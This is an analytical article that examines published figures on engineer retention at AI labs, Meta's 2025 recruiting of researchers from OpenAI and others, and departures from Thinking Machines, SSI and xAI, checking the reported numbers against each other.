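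Doubling is also a cautious assumption, because Anthropic roughly tripled in size between late 2023 and the end of 2024 and then grew more than fivefold in the next 21 months.

Working backwards gives equally odd results. With a ratio of 2.68, a lab that doubled would have lost engineers equal to 60% of the number it started with. Anthropic had about 940 staff at the end of 2024, and losing more than half of its engineers in a year would have been one of the biggest stories in the industry. Alternatively, if the 10.6% is right, the ratio implies how fast each company was growing:

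| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly loss implied by two-year retention | Growth implied by both figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 10.6% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 18.1% | 21% |
| Meta | 2.07 | 20.0% | 21% |

Growth of around 20% is far too slow for either Anthropic or OpenAI in this period, so their ratios look wrong. That rate is at least possible for Meta, and if Meta's engineers were leaving at the 9% a year that SignalFire later reported for large technology companies, the implied growth would be about 10%. At the same 9%, Google's ratio of 1.17 implies growth of 1.5%, which is also plausible.

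#### Looking for a definition that works

The ambiguity in SignalFire's word "growing" isn't the cause. Semafor described the figures as the ratio of incoming to outgoing engineers over one year, and its two-to-one ratio for Meta matches the 2.07. Even if 2.68 had been net growth per departure, the ratio of hires to departures would be only 3.68.

Mismatched denominators are not a sufficient explanation either. If SignalFire divided hires by the year's closing headcount and departures by its opening headcount, the lab that doubled its headcount would have a hiring rate of 55% and a loss rate of 10.6%, a ratio of 5.2.

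Interns could lower the ratio, since each adds one hire and one departure. But a lab of 1,000 people would need about 490 interns in a year to bring the ratio from 10.5 to 2.68.

The difference in periods could explain some of the gap. The 80% figure covers people who joined by early 2023, while the ratios cover roughly the year to summer 2025. Anthropic may have become worse at keeping people, but it's very unlikely to have become five or six times worse without anyone noticing.

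Job titles are the most promising explanation. SignalFire counted people with standard engineering titles, such as software engineer or data engineer, and excluded those with ambiguous titles. According to BestHub, 80% of Anthropic's engineers have the title "Member of Technical Staff", whatever their seniority. OpenAI also uses this title, while Meta and Google mostly use standard ones. This would explain why only the labs' ratios look wrong.

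If SignalFire missed these people both when they joined and when they left, the ratio would hardly change. It would fall only if the count missed a larger share of arrivals than of departures. That could happen if SignalFire classified people by their current job. Someone who joins Anthropic as a Member of Technical Staff would drop out of the count, while someone who leaves to become a software engineer at Google would stay in it. If the data included all departures but only a quarter of hires, a true ratio of 10.5 would appear as about 2.6. Using BestHub's figure, the data would include a fifth of hires, and the ratio would be 2.1. Both results are close to SignalFire's ratio, but this explanation is a guess, because SignalFire hasn't described its method in enough detail to check.

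The two sets of figures can't both describe Anthropic's engineers in the same period. The 80% figure is easier to believe because it is in line with other estimates for technology companies, and people would probably have noticed if a lab had replaced more than half of its engineers in a year. Zeki's ratio of 22 for Anthropic in 2025 is also much closer to ten than to 2.68.

Even accurate hires-to-departures ratios wouldn't show that Anthropic was best at keeping engineers, because faster growth raises the ratio. If both companies lost engineers at the same rate, Anthropic would reach 2.68 against OpenAI's 2.18 simply by growing 42% faster (1.68 ÷ 1.18). Google's ratio is the lowest of the four that OODA Loop lists, even though SignalFire's own August report names Google among the companies that are best at retaining engineers.

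That report separately analyzes how long engineers stay, usually measured at three or four years. SignalFire excluded the newer AI labs from this analysis because they "don't yet have long-term retention data". Semafor similarly warned that the labs' small headcounts and short histories made their retention difficult to assess, and so named Meta the best performer instead. SignalFire ranked the labs in May on two years of data, and it's reasonable to publish a two-year figure when no longer-term figure exists. But the exclusion means the 80% shouldn't be read as evidence of long-term loyalty.

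### SignalFire's interest in the figures

SignalFire manages about $3 billion and invests in young companies that build products with AI. It helps them recruit with data from Beacon, the platform that also produced the retention figures. Widely quoted statistics advertise the firm, so it has a reason to publish striking numbers. It has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, which isn't among the notable investments that the May report lists.

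Two months later SignalFire did work with Anthropic on a promotional article, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025). It alternates between advice from Heather Doshay, a SignalFire partner who specialises in hiring, and comments from Nick Lewis of Anthropic. Lewis was Head of Global GTM ("go-to-market") Recruiting, which covers sales and related work, so he wasn't in charge of hiring researchers. He is well placed to describe Anthropic's interviews and culture, but he had an interest in making the company sound like a good place to work.

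The article repeats the 80% figure without mentioning the two-year period or saying whom it covers, and calls it "world-class across the tech industry". It adds that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, as did 95% of those offered go-to-market jobs. A later summary on SignalFire's website gives only the 95% figure and presents it as Anthropic's overall acceptance rate.

Acceptance rates don't measure retention, because a lab can recruit well and still lose people a year later. The article attributes Anthropic's retention to its mission and culture, but it doesn't compare Anthropic with other labs on either, so it doesn't test that explanation.

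The May figures may still be right, but the firm that calculated them, the company that ranked first and the reporters who wanted a clear winner all benefited from the same simple story, and none of them had much reason to ask how many people were in the sample.

### The same numbers a year later

SignalFire's next annual report, published in June 2026, has a section on frontier labs that now includes xAI, but the report's text gives no new retention rate for any lab. It describes how the labs' staffing has come to resemble that of large technology companies and reports, for example, that human resources and recruiting make up 9.2% of the labs' employees.

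The older figures kept circulating. Enterprise DNA's write-up of the 2026 report combines the report's new hiring data with Anthropic's 80% and the August 2025 finding that the labs were adding engineers two to three times faster than they were losing them. In the same month of 2026, *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (Gergely, 2026) reported that Anthropic had the highest retention of all AI labs. It described SignalFire's data as consistent with the 2025 finding and gave the same 80%, 78% and 67%. A new group of hires would be unlikely to reproduce all three numbers exactly, so these are probably the 2025 figures repeated rather than a second result that confirms them.

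There is a little independent evidence from 2026. In August, the Thai news site RYT9 reported that the recruiter JC Christian had ranked the American technology companies whose staff were hardest to poach. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, xAI, Palantir and DeepMind. Christian's firm had spent six months interviewing senior executives, but the ranking came up in a discussion of engineers who install AI systems at customers' offices, not of researchers. Both Christian and SignalFire put Anthropic first, but SignalFire had DeepMind nearly level with Anthropic and OpenAI well behind.

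The 80% figure is weak evidence about retention at Anthropic in 2026 because it covers people who had joined by about early 2023, when the company had 85 employees. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, so even if all 85 had stayed, they would have made up 1.6% of the staff.

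## Summer 2025: Meta's hiring from rival labs

In June 2025, a few weeks after SignalFire published its retention figures, Meta began recruiting heavily from the labs SignalFire had compared. Meta's Llama 4 model had performed poorly, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025).

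Meta first recruited a leader, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that labels training data. He joined as part of a deal in which Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale (eWeek, *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*). On 30 June, Zuckerberg moved all of Meta's AI teams into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, became the organisation's co-leader. A small group within it, called TBD Lab, works on the most advanced models. Meta later used the distinction between TBD Lab and the wider organisation to dispute how many of its recruits had left.

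Zuckerberg also approached researchers himself. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of 2025 that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, he compiled a wish list and visited people at home, sometimes bringing soup.

### What the offers were worth

In mid-June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Uncapped podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in annual pay. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called such statements false, and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only "a small number of leadership roles" commanded a premium, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved, wrote that he had not received a $100 million signing bonus. The Decoder questioned whether Altman had heard the number internally or was trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting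 by raising everyone's expectations.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, seemed to support Altman's claim when he said he was "pretty sure it's real" (Wccftech), but he was describing a package of $100 million over four years. Under the terms Altman described, someone who stayed for four years would receive at least $500 million.

Even Mann's version works out at $25 million a year, far above normal pay. Fortune (2025) put the median for Meta's research scientists at around $400,000 and noted that stock and bonuses can double or triple a base salary. Tripling the $400,000 gives $1.2 million, about a twentieth of $25 million.

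Bloomberg reported a package of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on foundation models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, could have reached $1.5 billion over six years if bonuses and stock paid out in full. Stone called that figure "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch declined at first but joined some months later, and nobody has disclosed what he accepted, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

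Some reported pay figures are guesses stated as fact. The headline of 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) says Zuckerberg paid about 700 million yuan, or $100 million, to hire the researcher Jiahui Yu, but the article says only that Yu was probably one of the people who got that much.

Meta has confirmed that it paid a few leaders a premium and has disputed the best-known figures. It probably paid tens of millions of dollars a year to some people, but it is unclear how many.

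### Who moved

The first moves to Meta that OpenAI confirmed were those of Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who all worked in its Zurich office (DealStreetAsia's *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence team'*). They had helped set up the office in late 2024. The Wall Street Journal first reported their moves on 25 June, and a day later TechCrunch reported that of Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models (SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab*, 2025).

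Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June named eleven researchers. eWeek counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, which makes AI hardware. In mid-July, WIRED reported that Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung were also leaving OpenAI for Meta. Combining the memo with these reports gives 18 researchers:

| Named by | From OpenAI | From Google DeepMind | From Anthropic | From elsewhere |
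|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai, Trapit Bansal | | | |
| 30 June | Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Joel Pobar | Johan Schalkwyk (Sesame) |
| Early August | Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung | | Anton Bakhtin | Ruoming Pang (Apple) |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The table leaves out executives, such as Wang, Friedman and Daniel Gross, who came from the startup Safe Superintelligence.

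Twelve people would have been about 0.7% of OpenAI's staff even at its September 2024 size of 1,700. As in 2024, the group that left was small but senior. Reuters credits Zhao with helping to create ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Ren with helping to lead post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one.

A leaked list suggests that press reports missed quite a few people. On 19 July, a user on X posted what was supposedly a list of the new team's 44 members, obtained from an anonymous Meta employee (NDTV). According to the post, 40% came from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI, or about 18, 9 and 7 people, which leaves about 10 from elsewhere.

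If the list is right, reporters had found most of the recruits from OpenAI but only about a quarter of those from DeepMind. That is plausible, since the press was following a fight between Zuckerberg and Altman. But nobody has verified the list, and "from OpenAI" could include people who had worked there earlier and joined Meta from elsewhere. The pay range of $10 million to $100 million a year per person was the poster's own estimate. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* reproduces the poster's wording, which includes the word "likely".

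### Why the tallies differ

Different outlets reported that OpenAI lost four, seven or ten researchers, and most of these counts were correct. Seven is the number of OpenAI researchers named in Zuckerberg's memo. Palazzolo and Huang, in *What Zuckerberg’s New AI Team is Good At*, noted that Meta had hired 14 researchers but announced only 11. The other three are almost certainly the Zurich researchers, whom the memo left out. Adding them to the seven gives ten, the number in The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

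SiliconANGLE's headline of 26 June and *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025), published two days later, each report a different group of four OpenAI researchers going to Meta.

Lists of names can also be incomplete or out of date. Reuters' mid-July list has 17 names, including executives, but omits the three Zurich researchers, although Reuters had already carried the news of their move in *Meta hires three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports* (2025). CNN warned that its list, which KION carried, might be incomplete. In August, Burleigh (2025) still wrote "at least seven" in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, which was true, although twelve names were already public.

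Machine-compiled counts are also inconsistent. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, 24 of them (59%) to Meta. Another Keenable version, made with the same tool for the same period, lists 50 moves, 26 of them (52%) to Meta. The first version excludes moves involving companies such as Microsoft, as well as two Meta hires for which no source gave a month. The two versions also date some moves differently, since the first lists 13 researchers arriving at Meta in June 2025, while the second lists only 11 moves of any kind that month.

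In both counts, more than half of the moves were to Meta, but their agreement is weak evidence because they were built from the same press coverage. The 41-move version also leaves out reported moves. Of its 14 moves in 2026, six were to OpenAI, five to Anthropic and one to DeepMind, which leaves at most two to Meta. TNW reports that Meta hired five founding members of Thinking Machines in spring 2026, so at least three of them must be missing. The same version has nobody joining OpenAI in 2025, although two people returned there from Meta that August.

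Its source for the Zurich researchers is a machine-written article, TBPN Digest's *Meta poaches entire OpenAI Zurich office* (2025), which gets the third researcher's name wrong. The claim that the three were the entire office also seems to come from that article. Reuters reported only that they worked in the office.

### Altman's claim about OpenAI's best people

Altman said on the same podcast in mid-June that "none of our best people" had accepted Meta's offers. This was about a week before the Zurich departures became public, and he may well have believed it. Burleigh quoted the remark again in August, when at least twelve researchers had left, without mentioning that it was almost seven weeks old.

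By then the claim about OpenAI's "best" people was very hard to defend. "Best" is a matter of opinion, but Zhao, Yu and Ren had all helped build models that OpenAI was selling, and Meta valued Zhao enough to make him chief scientist of the new group in July (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI seems to have valued him too. According to a Financial Times report that The Decoder (2025) summarises, Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI soon after joining Meta and had signed paperwork to do so before Meta offered him the title.

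Altman later softened the claim, conceding that a "few great people" had left, Jackson reported. His actions also suggest that he took the losses seriously. In a memo to staff, he wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" but also hinted that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay (Jones, 2025, *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*). OpenAI later let new employees' stock vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

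### Amodei's claim about Anthropic

On a podcast released on 30 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that compared with other companies "a lot fewer people from Anthropic have been caught by these" offers, and that this was "not for lack of trying" (The Singju Post). He added that Anthropic had refused to raise anyone's pay to match an offer, because it assigns each employee a level and doesn't negotiate.

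Two people reportedly moved from Anthropic to Meta, compared with twelve from OpenAI. The two who left Anthropic were returning to Meta. Pobar had spent about 11 years there before joining Anthropic in 2023, and Bakhtin had also worked there, according to IQ.wiki's *Anton Bakhtin*, a weak source. Former colleagues are easier to recruit than strangers, so these two moves are little evidence of how the rest of Anthropic's staff would have responded to offers from Meta.

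But Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI, so it would have lost fewer people even at the same rate. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 2,300 in late 2025 (Fortune), which suggests roughly 1,500 in mid-2025. If the two labs had lost the same share of their staff, OpenAI would have had six times as many employees, or about 9,000. That is more than five times its size in September 2024, so Anthropic's loss rate was almost certainly lower.

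Because only two people went from Anthropic to Meta, it is harder to say whether Anthropic's staff were really less willing to leave. If employees of both labs were equally likely to go to Meta, and OpenAI was 1.8 times as large, as it was in late 2024, Anthropic would supply two or fewer of the 14 people about 8% of the time. If OpenAI was three times as large by summer 2025, the chance rises to 28%. The Zurich researchers also moved together, and treating them as one decision raises the 8% to about 14%. The numbers somewhat support Amodei's view, but the difference could still be due to luck.

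These calculations also assume that Meta tried equally hard to recruit from both labs. Amodei said he had talked to "plenty of people" who turned offers down, and Mann also described colleagues refusing them, so Meta did approach Anthropic's staff. But neither Meta nor the two labs have published how many offers it made. If Meta made 60 offers at OpenAI and 10 at Anthropic, then 12 and 2 acceptances would be the same 20% rate. If it made 60 at each, Anthropic's staff would have been one-sixth as likely to accept.

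Meta may well have wanted fewer people from Anthropic. Jones found that the new team had particular expertise in image generation, perception, synthetic data and reasoning, and thought Meta was planning models that work with voice and images. OpenAI and DeepMind had many specialists in images and video, while Anthropic had concentrated more on text and code.

Amodei's statement is probably true, and it is better supported than Altman's. These numbers are not evidence for or against Amodei's explanation that people stayed because they believed in the mission.

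### The first resignations

People began leaving the new organisation within weeks. WIRED confirmed at least three resignations in August 2025, including those of Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who returned to OpenAI. Business Insider counted at least eight departures, including engineers and a product director, Chaya Nayak, who also went to OpenAI. Particle.news' *Meta's Superintelligence Labs Faces Early Churn as New Hires Return to OpenAI* reports both counts.

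Meta's spokesperson Dave Arnold told The Verge that only Knight had left TBD Lab, and that Verma and a third researcher, Rishabh Agarwal, had never started in roles there. The Decoder called this "PR hair-splitting". That criticism is partly fair, because Verma had accepted a job at Meta and then gone back to OpenAI, whichever team he was meant to join. But Meta's distinction is fair for some of the others. Agarwal had been at the company for about five months, so he joined before the new organisation existed, and Nayak wasn't a summer recruit either. The eight departures are evidence of turnover across Meta's AI teams, but only a few suggest that the new hires regretted moving.

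By then, Meta had paused most hiring for the organisation while it planned its 2026 headcount, according to BrainAI Pro's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). In October, it cut about 600 jobs from the wider organisation but none from TBD Lab.

Meta also lost people to rivals for much of 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that xAI hired more than a dozen of Meta's AI researchers and engineers. The table above lists 16 arrivals from other frontier labs, excluding Knight and Verma, who joined and then left. Meta lost at least 13 people to xAI and Nayak to OpenAI, so on these figures it had a net gain of about two people for the year.

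This is probably too pessimistic. Using the leaked list's numbers for OpenAI and DeepMind instead would raise the arrivals to about 29 and the net flow to about 15. The people who arrived were also probably more senior, on average, than those who left. Still, counting only arrivals makes Meta's year look much better than it was.

#### The authors of the first Llama paper

Meta also had losses to make up for. Jackson reported that, by August 2025, only three of the 14 researchers credited on its 2023 paper introducing Llama still worked there. The paper came out in February 2023, so 11 had left in about two and a half years, or roughly 46% a year. At the 20% a year implied by Meta's 64% two-year retention, about eight would have remained.

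Fourteen people is a small group, and writers chose this paper because so many of its authors had left. But the gap between three and eight is wide, and it suggests that Meta had trouble keeping the people who built its best-known models. Most of those who left presumably did so before the summer of 2025, so their departures are better read as a reason for the hiring than as a result of it.

### Did the gain last?

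Meta's hiring from rival labs in summer 2025 partly succeeded. Meta kept enough of its recruits for long enough to release new models, but by autumn 2026 it had lost several of the best known and was still recruiting replacements.

The 18 researchers in the table are a useful group to follow because the list was fixed before anyone knew who would leave. At least two had left by August 2026. Yu resigned that month, after 14 months, to start a company, and 智东西 reported that Pang had left too. Two departures would be ordinary, since about two of the 18 would have left by then at SignalFire's annual attrition rate of 9% for engineers, and about four at 20%. The true number may be higher because some people leave without publicity. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in July 2026 that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some for OpenAI.

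A typical departure rate is a fairly poor result for researchers with extraordinary pay. Large packages that pay out over several years are supposed to make leaving expensive, so one would expect these researchers to stay longer than most engineers. But they also had far more offers from elsewhere.

Tulloch's exit drew the most attention, though he isn't one of the 18 because he joined later in 2025. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September that he was leaving after less than a year, and the Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed it at the time. Meta had also lost its longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who left to found a company.

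In June 2026, Meta Superintelligence Labs recruited three founders of the security startup Virtue AI and some of their staff (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). The two companies parted ways just over three months later, and a Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

Meta could still attract people. Besides the five founding members of Thinking Machines, it hired Luke Metz in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Metz had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines only that January. His hiring is a gain for Meta, but he has changed labs twice in eight months and may not stay long.

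Retention is also only one way to judge the spending. Zuckerberg wanted better models, and starting in April 2026 Yu's team released Muse Spark, which reasons over text and images, and then models that generate images and video. Tulloch put off leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant. Both men therefore finished much of the work Meta hired them to do, but Meta now has to build its next models without them.

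## Startups founded by departing researchers, and the people who went back

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of the most senior people to leave OpenAI in 2024, each started a company to build advanced AI. Both companies raised billions of dollars and then lost co-founders to larger labs. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, lost four of its six co-founders, three of whom returned to OpenAI. These moves complicate the count of who lost researchers, because the same person can count as a departure one year and a hire the next.

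### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, about a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). The company has stayed very small, reportedly with 10 employees in September 2024 (Reuters, carried by Business Day, 2024), about 20 in March 2025 (a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe Superintelligence*), and more than 50 in August 2026 (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

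Few of those employees are known to have come from frontier labs. Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* (March 2025) reported that SSI's Tel Aviv office had recruited fewer than ten researchers from Google Research, which is separate from DeepMind, and some Google programmers. The other hires it named were a Tel Aviv University lecturer on unpaid leave, an engineer from a blockchain company and another from an algorithmic trading firm. The forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) could verify only two people at SSI, Sutskever and Levy, who had held senior technical jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind.

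The true number may be higher, because SSI's staff generally don't name their employer on social media. This could also inflate the retention rates of the labs they left, but only slightly, because SSI is small. Even if all 50 employees had come from OpenAI, they would be about 3% of the 1,700 people who worked there in September 2024.

Gross, SSI's chief executive, left on 29 June 2025. In a message to staff and investors published by SSI (2025), Sutskever wrote that he was now chief executive and Levy was president, and that Gross's time at the company had "been winding down". Gross joined Meta, where CTech expected him to work closely with Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman. Friedman was already his business partner, and their investment firm had invested in SSI. Gross had come from outside the frontier labs and had handled computing power and fundraising, so SSI did not lose a lead researcher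 when he left.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati launched Thinking Machines on 18 February 2025. Business Standard's *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker*, a Reuters story, described a team of about 30, roughly two-thirds of them from OpenAI. These are probably the same 20 OpenAI hires that Reuters reported separately. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, wrote that "at least seven" of the 29 announced staff had worked at OpenAI, which is consistent with the two-thirds figure but doesn't confirm it.

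Twenty people would have been a little over 1% of OpenAI's staff, but some of them were very senior. Lightspeed, one of the startup's investors, lists six co-founders on its page *Thinking Machines*: Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. According to Contrary Research, the five besides Murati had also worked at OpenAI.

Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, and Contrary Research writes that Murati had recruited him by January 2025, about five months later. A directional ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic counts his first move in Anthropic's favour but leaves out his second, because he went to a third company. A lab can therefore do well on that ratio without keeping the people it hires.

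#### The January 2026 departures

Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave, joining Meta in October 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported his pay as $1.5 billion, but that is the disputed figure for the earlier offer he turned down.

Five more people left in a single week of January 2026, four of them for OpenAI. On Wednesday 14 January, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning. Schoenholz was a member of the founding team but not a co-founder. According to The Decoder, Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message during a company meeting, which reportedly caught Murati off guard. The other two people left on Thursday.

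The companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, cite a report by the publication Core Memory that Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo wrote in a memo obtained by Bloomberg that Zoph told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo also wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Zoph and the two companies either didn't respond to Kahn and Goldman or declined to comment on the record.

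The two accounts agree that Murati fired Zoph but differ on why. Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". If so, Zoph was probably going to leave anyway.

#### Who is left

Weng stepped down in July 2026. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* quotes her as writing that the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had confirmed her return. Her exit left two of the six co-founders at Thinking Machines:

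| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines | Went to | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Reportedly moving to Anthropic |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Joined Meta in August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | |
| Mira Murati | Still there | | |
| John Schulman | Still there | | |

The losses went beyond the co-founders. Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026), published in May, found that 13 of the 42 people on the founding team had left, based on LinkedIn profiles and four unnamed sources. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. The Next Web had counted five at Meta three weeks earlier, so some people may have moved in between, or the earlier count may have missed them. The founding team had grown from the roughly 30 people Reuters and Goldman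 counted at the launch, presumably through early hires.

Yet Thinking Machines was growing fast, reaching more than 150 people by May 2026, according to Business Insider's source. To grow from 42 people to 150 after losing 13 founding members, it must have hired at least 121, or 9.3 for each of those departures. That is well above Zeki's figure of 5.7 for OpenAI in 2025, even though reporters were treating Thinking Machines as an example of a lab that couldn't keep its staff. If ten later hires had also left, the ratio would drop to OpenAI's 5.7.

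Thinking Machines also recruited from the companies that were hiring away its staff. Its new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, came from Meta, as did Kenny Yu, who had been a member of Meta's TBD Lab. Carina Hong, who runs the startup Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines had tried harder than any other company to poach her researchers.

### What return hires do to the totals

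When someone leaves a lab such as OpenAI for a startup and later returns, the lab has one departure and one arrival, but no lasting net loss. Most lists of departures still include that person.

Suppose a lab of 1,000 people hires 300 new people in a year and loses 100, 20 of whom return that same year. Headcount grows by 220 however we count the returns. If we count every move, the lab made 320 hires and had 100 departures, so the ratio of hires to departures is 3.2 and attrition is 10%. If we leave out both moves by the 20 who returned, it made 300 hires and had 80 departures, so the ratio is 3.75 and attrition is 8%. The first method is better for measuring disruption and the second for measuring lasting losses. Published figures should be accompanied by the method used, but the ones discussed so far aren't.

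The two-year retention rate also depends on how returning employees are counted. A person who leaves after 18 months and returns five months later is at the company on their second anniversary, so a snapshot on that date would count them as retained, but a method that stops counting people when they first leave would not. If the second stint counts as a new hire, someone like Metz, who left again after about seven months, counts as another hire the company failed to retain.

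Most of the people OpenAI lost to Murati's startup, Thinking Machines, have not returned. About 20 people from OpenAI were on the startup's launch team. At least four have gone back: Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Weng. OpenAI hired six founding members in total, including Weng, so at most six were returning. That puts OpenAI's net loss at roughly 14 to 16 people, or 15 to 17 after Metz left again.

About three times as many people moved from OpenAI to Thinking Machines (20) as moved the other way (six), though the January headlines gave the opposite impression. Those 20 were 1.2% of OpenAI's staff, while the six were 14% of the startup's founding team, so a founding member of Thinking Machines was roughly 12 times as likely to join OpenAI as an OpenAI employee was to join Thinking Machines. The comparison is crude because the moves happened at different times and a startup has few jobs to offer,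 but it does explain how OpenAI could lose more people than it got back and still do its rival much more damage.

Return hires are too few to matter across the whole of OpenAI. Four people are about 0.2% of its 1,700 staff, and adding the two who came back from Meta in August 2025 brings the share to just under 0.4%. Returns matter more in counts of senior departures. Zoph, one of the three leaders who announced on 25 September 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI, was back by January 2026. Counting his return as "no net loss" leaves out the almost 16 months OpenAI went without him and the much higher pay it may have had to offer to get him back.

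### xAI's co-founders

SignalFire's 2025 retention figures left out xAI, so the most complete public record of retention there covers the eleven people who founded it with Elon Musk in 2023. All eleven have left, the last two in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

| Left | Co-founders | Known destination |
|---|---|---|
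| 2024 | Kyle Kosic | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Started a venture capital firm |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Advisory role at xAI |
| February 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba, Toby Pohlen | |
| March 2026 | Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | |

Several of these details come from weak sources: Vucense for Kosic's move to OpenAI, SentiSense's *All 11 xAI Founders Left, Elon Musk Rebuilds After Leadership Exodus* for Babuschkin's venture firm, and AI Directory for some of the 2026 dates. The overall sequence is more reliable because it agrees with counts published at the time. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reported six departures as of 11 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nine by mid-March. The Decoder's "half" counts Musk among the co-founders. Excluding him,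 six of eleven, or 55%, had left.

Yang is a borderline case because he moved to an advisory role after being diagnosed with Lyme disease. Counting him as still at the company would make the count ten of eleven.

The group had come from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tesla and the University of Toronto. It is unclear where most of them went next, and The Next Web treated this as an open question in an article published the day after Nordeen left. Only Kosic is known to have joined another frontier lab, so it would be wrong to count xAI's losses as gains for its rivals.

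#### How unusual are these losses?

A high but realistic yardstick is attrition of 20% a year, the rate implied by SignalFire's retention figure for Meta. The last column shows roughly how many people each group would have lost at that rate:

| Group | People | Period | Left | Expected at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI co-founders | 3 | June 2024 to August 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| Thinking Machines founding team | 42 | February 2025 to May 2026 | 13 | 10 |
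| Thinking Machines co-founders | 6 | February 2025 to July 2026 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI co-founders, excluding Musk | 11 | Three years to March 2026 | 11 | 5 |

SSI's loss is unremarkable. Thinking Machines lost 13 of its founding team, compared with the 10 expected under the yardstick, a difference that could be chance. At 9% a year it would have lost only five, so retention was poor but not unheard of. Retention was worse among the company's six co-founders. At 20% a year, four or more of them would leave in that time only about once in 20 cases.

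xAI is in a different class. Even if half of the remaining co-founders had left every year, one or two would probably still have been there after three years. Eight of the eleven went in the first three months of 2026.

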